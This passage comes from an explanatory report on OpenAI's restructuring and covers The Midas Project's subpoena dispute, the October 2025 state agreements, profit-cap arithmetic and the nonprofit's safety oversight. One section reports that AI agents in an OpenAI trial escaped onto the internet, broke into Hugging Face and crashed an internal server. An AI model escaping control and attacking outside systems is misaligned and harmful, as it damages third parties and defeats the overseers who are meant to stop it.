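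Kwon was roughly right that the group started around the time of Musk's first lawsuit. But its first campaign was against Cognition, and in his public replies Kwon offered no evidence of a link beyond the timing and a shared opposition to the restructuring. O'Leary's question is a bit harder to dismiss, because a group can truthfully say that no competitor funds it while one of its donors owns shares in a competitor. It would be reasonable to ask about that, but answering wouldn't require everything the group had ever written about OpenAI's structure.

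Michael Page, a former litigator and OpenAI employee who had worked with Not For Private Gain, accepted that the countersuit gave OpenAI a right to seek evidence of harassment by Musk. But he thought such requests had to be narrow and well-founded, and that OpenAI's were neither. He pointed out that The Midas Project, unlike Encode, had filed nothing in Musk's case. The common factor among the subpoenaed groups he knew of was that they had campaigned against the restructuring.

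James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told The Verge that it was hard to see how the groups' funding was relevant to the lawsuit, and called it "really oppressive" to treat small nonprofits like large corporate opponents. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, also criticized the company. He wrote, "at what is possibly a risk to my whole career", that this "doesn't seem great", and that OpenAI must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

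In OpenAI's defence, Johnston's subpoena did not mention SB 53, a California AI safety bill that OpenAI had asked Encode about while legislators were still debating it. Kwon's description of the process was also partly accurate. Lawyers told Johnston he did not have to produce everything, and by October he had not done so. In August, after seeing the scope of OpenAI's demands, a judge said the court was reconsidering how much evidence the company could seek about Musk's attempts to buy it. By mid-October, Kwon was saying this stage of the lawsuit had closed. There is no known court ruling on the Midas subpoenas.

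Because of the subpoenas, Johnston had to find a lawyer during the weeks when the attorneys general were settling the terms of the restructuring. When he later tried to buy legal insurance, every insurer turned him down, at least one explicitly because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. He called this "another way of constraining speech". The group kept criticising OpenAI, but Johnston thought someone less experienced might have stopped.

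Musk's own case ended on 18 May 2026. A nine-person advisory jury found that he had sued too late, and Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jury did not consider whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. Musk said he would appeal.

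## The October 2025 terms measured against the group's objections

California and Delaware accepted the restructuring on terms that keep the nonprofit in charge of safety but weaken its control over the rest of the business. They did not require OpenAI to keep the profit caps. For The Midas Project, this was a mixed result on nonprofit control and a poor one on limiting profits.

### What the two states accepted

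The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October, sets out the terms most fully. As OpenAI's lawyers had promised in May, the nonprofit alone appoints the PBC's directors, can remove them, and must approve any sale of the company or change to its mission. Not For Private Gain found that the PBC's certificate of incorporation also lets other shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months.

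The main addition concerned safety. On safety and security decisions, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's existing Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures and halt a model's release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds for release.

Because the nonprofit and the PBC had almost the same directors, the states also asked for some separation between the two boards. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can attend the PBC's board meetings but can't be a PBC director. OpenAI had a year to find at least one more director who would serve only the nonprofit.

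The PBC must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. Its senior staff must be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter, and the nonprofit must give him 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control. A San Francisco court settles any dispute over the agreement. These terms improve on ordinary PBC law, though members of the public still can't sue.

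### Answers to the seven questions

The final terms satisfy one of the August letter's seven questions, partly satisfy three and fail the other three.

| Question in the August letter | Final terms | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Only on safety and security; otherwise directors balance the two | Partly met |
| Does the nonprofit keep full control? | It appoints and can remove directors, but no longer manages the business | Partly met |
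| Do its directors have a financial interest? | Most PBC directors must be independent, but the PBC's board decides who is; no duty to publish their interests | Partly met |
| Do the profit caps stay? | No; the nonprofit gets 26 percent of the stock and a warrant | Refused |
| Does AGI stay under the nonprofit's control? | No, apart from its powers over safety and over directors | Refused |
| Does the Charter still apply? | The PBC must publish it and use its principles | Met |
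| Will OpenAI publish its operating agreement and profit estimates? | The terms require neither | Refused |

The rating of "met" is slightly generous for the Charter. Not For Private Gain pointed out that the Charter's promise to help a rival isn't in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, so it doesn't legally bind the company. But a lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got", which suggests the state would object if OpenAI dropped it.

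The outcome on AGI came partly from a separate deal with Microsoft. Previously, OpenAI could end Microsoft's access to its new technology by declaring that it had built AGI. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains that Microsoft now keeps access to OpenAI's models, including any AGI, through 2032, and that an independent panel must verify any declaration that OpenAI has built AGI. Not For Private Gain called the change "a poignant loss", though it recognised that nonprofit control of AGI would have been hard to combine with selling shares to the public.

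The independence rule has done little to resolve the group's concerns about directors' interests. Not For Private Gain (2026) reported that six of the nonprofit's ten directors had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Two of the six, who had joined in July 2026, run companies that are OpenAI customers.

### What the nonprofit got for the caps

OpenAI valued the nonprofit's 26 percent stake at about $130 billion. It said the warrant would give the nonprofit "significant additional equity" if the share price rose more than tenfold, but did not say how many shares that would be.

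thezvi, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, quoted The Midas Project's response. The group said the public was giving up "tens or hundreds of billions of dollars it was already entitled to", and that OpenAI might be "one of the worst financially performing nonprofits in history". When an OpenAI employee pointed out that the nonprofit's stake was worth nearly as much as all of Anthropic, Johnston replied that by OpenAI's own account it should be worth about three Anthropics.

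In a simplified example, whether the nonprofit does better under the old profit caps or with ordinary stock depends on OpenAI's total lifetime profits, here P billion dollars. The finance columnist Matt Levine, cited by thezvi, estimated that investors could take at most about $272 billion under the caps. If they took that sum first and the nonprofit received the rest, the nonprofit would have received P − 272, or nothing if P is below 272. With ordinary stock it receives 0.26 × P. The two amounts are equal when 0.74 × P = 272, which makes P about 368, and above that the nonprofit would have received more under the caps.

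| OpenAI's total profits | Nonprofit's share under the caps | Nonprofit's share with 26 percent |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $0 | $52 billion |
| $368 billion | $96 billion | $96 billion |
| $1 trillion | $728 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4,728 billion | $1,300 billion |

So the nonprofit is better off with the stock if OpenAI is merely very successful, and far worse off if OpenAI earns what its founders hoped. If OpenAI will earn either $200 billion or $1 trillion, the two arrangements have the same expected value for the nonprofit when the chance of $1 trillion is exactly 10 percent. Anyone who thinks the chance is higher should prefer the old caps, and OpenAI's leaders have often talked as though it is higher.

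The example leaves out several things, and most of them help OpenAI's case:

- Later investors had caps of their own, which would have come out of profits before the nonprofit's share. Every extra $100 billion owed to them raises the break-even point by about $135 billion.
- If the planned 20 percent annual rise in the caps applied to the whole $272 billion, investors' maximum would pass $1 trillion after eight years, and the nonprofit might have got nothing from a trillion dollars earned after that.
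- The warrant adds something to the nonprofit's side.
- The nonprofit can sell stock long before OpenAI pays out any profits, and money now is worth more than money in 2045.
- New share sales shrink the 26 percent. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. Not For Private Gain calculated that if all of that bought new stock, the nonprofit's stake fell to 22.3 percent, worth about $190 billion.

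According to a New York Times report on the nonprofit's 2025 tax filing, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), the nonprofit held about $140.2 billion in equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares at the end of 2025. The $26.8 billion is presumably the warrant, since IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on the same filing, describes the total as covering both shares and warrants. That sum is substantial, but much smaller than the nonprofit's $468 billion shortfall in the trillion-dollar example.

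The filing also supports OpenAI's argument that the old claim had little practical use. The nonprofit began 2025 with about $14 million on hand. It gave away about $41 million that year, and by December 2026 it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months, according to IT之家. Not For Private Gain calls this slow for an organisation of its size, since $1 billion is well under 1 percent of its assets.

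One reader of thezvi's post objected that investors would have abandoned OpenAI if it had kept its unconventional structure, leaving the nonprofit with a larger share of a much less valuable company. Neither this objection nor OpenAI's own fundraising argument explains why the caps on earlier investors' profits had to be removed.

It is hard to tell how closely either state examined the price. California's agreement relies on OpenAI's assurance that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. Aguilar and Bracy (2026) wrote in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status* that no independent appraiser had confirmed this. Their claim may be too strong, because Delaware hired the investment bank Moelis to analyse the transaction. But Delaware's announcement doesn't include Moelis's conclusion about the price.

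The Midas Project was therefore probably right that the nonprofit gave up more than it received, at least if one takes OpenAI's stated ambitions seriously. The phrase "already entitled to" is too strong, because the nonprofit had a claim on profits that OpenAI might never have earned. Not For Private Gain was more cautious. It said its verdict depended largely on the warrant, but called it unlikely that the stock and warrant together were worth as much as the old claim. It also said the nonprofit had done better than it would have under the first plan, when press reports put its stake at about $30 billion.

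### Doubts about the safety committee

On control, The Midas Project worried mainly about how OpenAI would define "safety and security issues", to which the duty to consider only the mission applies. The group expected OpenAI to argue that most business decisions, including those on pricing, partnerships, release dates and the division of computing power, fall outside that phrase. Shareholders' interests could then determine most of the company's strategy, and the mission would govern only "an artificially narrow set of decisions they deem easy or costless".

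The attorneys general were more confident. California's Rob Bonta said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the concessions ensured OpenAI would prioritise safety and use charitable assets for their intended purpose. Delaware's Kathy Jennings said in her department's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) that OpenAI had accepted a structure that "requires primacy for safety and security".

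Not For Private Gain called the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the December 2024 plan but still considered it contrary to the charitable mission. The Midas Project was comparing the terms with the structure OpenAI had before, so the two views are compatible. Even thezvi, who called the financial terms theft, was "reasonably happy" with the terms on control and thought they had "real teeth".

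Not For Private Gain, however, shared the worry about definitions. The committee's exact powers are in an unpublished board document from September 2024, and the group regretted that the duty to put the mission first doesn't explicitly cover lobbying. It also thought the warrant might tempt the nonprofit to favour speed over caution, because it understood that the warrant required the share price to rise tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI wrote "after 15 years" in its announcement, which would reduce the reward for haste, so whether the concern is justified depends on terms that OpenAI hasn't published.

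Alnoor Ebrahim, a management scholar at Tufts University, told Fortune (2026) that it would be hard to hold either board accountable for safety because neither organisation's mission explicitly mentions it. The agreements partly address this by giving the committee specific powers that a state can enforce. But a director who must consider "only the mission" gets little guidance from it on how much risk to accept.

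### The first year under the agreements

The best evidence that the committee does something is Kolter's May 2026 testimony in Musk's lawsuit. He said there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that on many other occasions the committee's requests for more information had also delayed a model. According to Not For Private Gain, he also said nobody had pushed back.

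This counts against the view that the committee does nothing in practice, but it doesn't show that the October terms led it to act. The committee is older than those terms, and neither the dates of the two requests nor the reasons for them are public.

A harder test came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was trialling escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the agent trial but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed cybersecurity tests three days later. OpenAI recognised its models' part in the attack only after Hugging Face made the break-in public.

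Decisions about how to test a dangerous model, and when to stop, are about safety and security. If the committee did not hear about the earlier warning signs, The Midas Project's fear of a narrow definition would look well founded, though poor internal communication could also explain it. OpenAI has not said what the committee knew, but it has said the committee will oversee its investigation of the attack.

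Not For Private Gain's September 2026 review checked 20 OpenAI commitments against public evidence. It rated the company compliant on five and presumed it compliant on eight more, where there was no sign of a breach but often no way to check. It rated three "potentially noncompliant": considering only the mission on safety matters, giving the nonprofit enough resources, and having a majority of independent directors. The remaining four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due.

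The rating on resources is probably the most telling. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March 2026, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that any of its staff work on overseeing the PBC. Part-time directors would struggle to supervise a company of this size without staff of their own. In the Musk trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said that the PBC "ensures safety". Someone who saw the nonprofit as the PBC's supervisor on safety would be unlikely to describe them this way.

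OpenAI met the deadline for another nonprofit-only director. It appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on 9 September 2026, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year. California's text can be read as requiring a director who was already on the board in 2025, but Delaware's requires only two directors outside the PBC's board. Even the *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that the appointment complied, though it calls it the bare minimum, done at the last minute. The timing complaint is a bit unfair, as OpenAI had about six weeks to spare, but nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sit on both boards.

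Christiano is a stronger choice than the agreement required. While at OpenAI, he helped develop a standard method for training AI models with human feedback, then left in 2021 and founded a research centre on AI alignment. Сизов (2026) reported in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* that he would also join the Safety and Security Committee. On joining, Christiano wrote that he saw a significant risk of catastrophic loss of control over AI, and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level.

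The PBC's first annual report was due around the end of October 2026. None had appeared when Not For Private Gain published its review in September, and none seems to be public yet. The agreement requires a report "at least annually" but sets no date, so OpenAI could dispute that a report is late. The report would be the obvious place to define "safety and security" and explain the two delays.

In November 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued both the nonprofit and the PBC over the Hugging Face attack. AP's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reported that he accused OpenAI of making deceptive claims about safety. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. Its first page cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance,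 not its charity law, so the suit apparently does not rely on the October terms. The suit shows that Bonta is willing to take OpenAI to court, but it is weak evidence that those terms work.

The Midas Project has also turned to California's AI safety law. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the group's September 2026 allegation that OpenAI released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control. The law allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, so a complaint under it doesn't depend on the nonprofit's willingness to confront the PBC.

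### Evidence of the group's influence

Other critics used The Midas Project's research to check the agreements. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain cited The OpenAI Files when it questioned whether some directors were independent, and cited the August letter on OpenAI's lack of openness. Its 2026 review again referred readers to The OpenAI Files for details of directors' commercial ties.

No public evidence shows that The Midas Project influenced the attorneys general. Jennings opened her review in October 2024, eight months before The OpenAI Files appeared, and in her announcement she attributed OpenAI's reversal on control to "engagement and prompting" by herself and Bonta. Aguilar and Bracy, whose coalition organised the California petition, claim credit for the state's intervention. Not For Private Gain thanked that coalition, the signatories of its own April letter, former OpenAI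 employees and "all the other public advocates", but did not name The Midas Project.

Some of the final terms, such as the conflict-of-interest policies and the commitment to the Charter, resemble what the group wanted, but its campaign may not explain them. Not For Private Gain had raised the Charter in May, and officials reviewing a charity would normally look at conflicts of interest anyway. OpenAI conceded nothing on the profit caps or the operating agreement, although the states could have demanded outright what the August letter asked for on both. The group may still have added to the pressure for stricter terms, since its report and letter drew attention while the attorneys general were negotiating, but those negotiations were private and there is little evidence either way.
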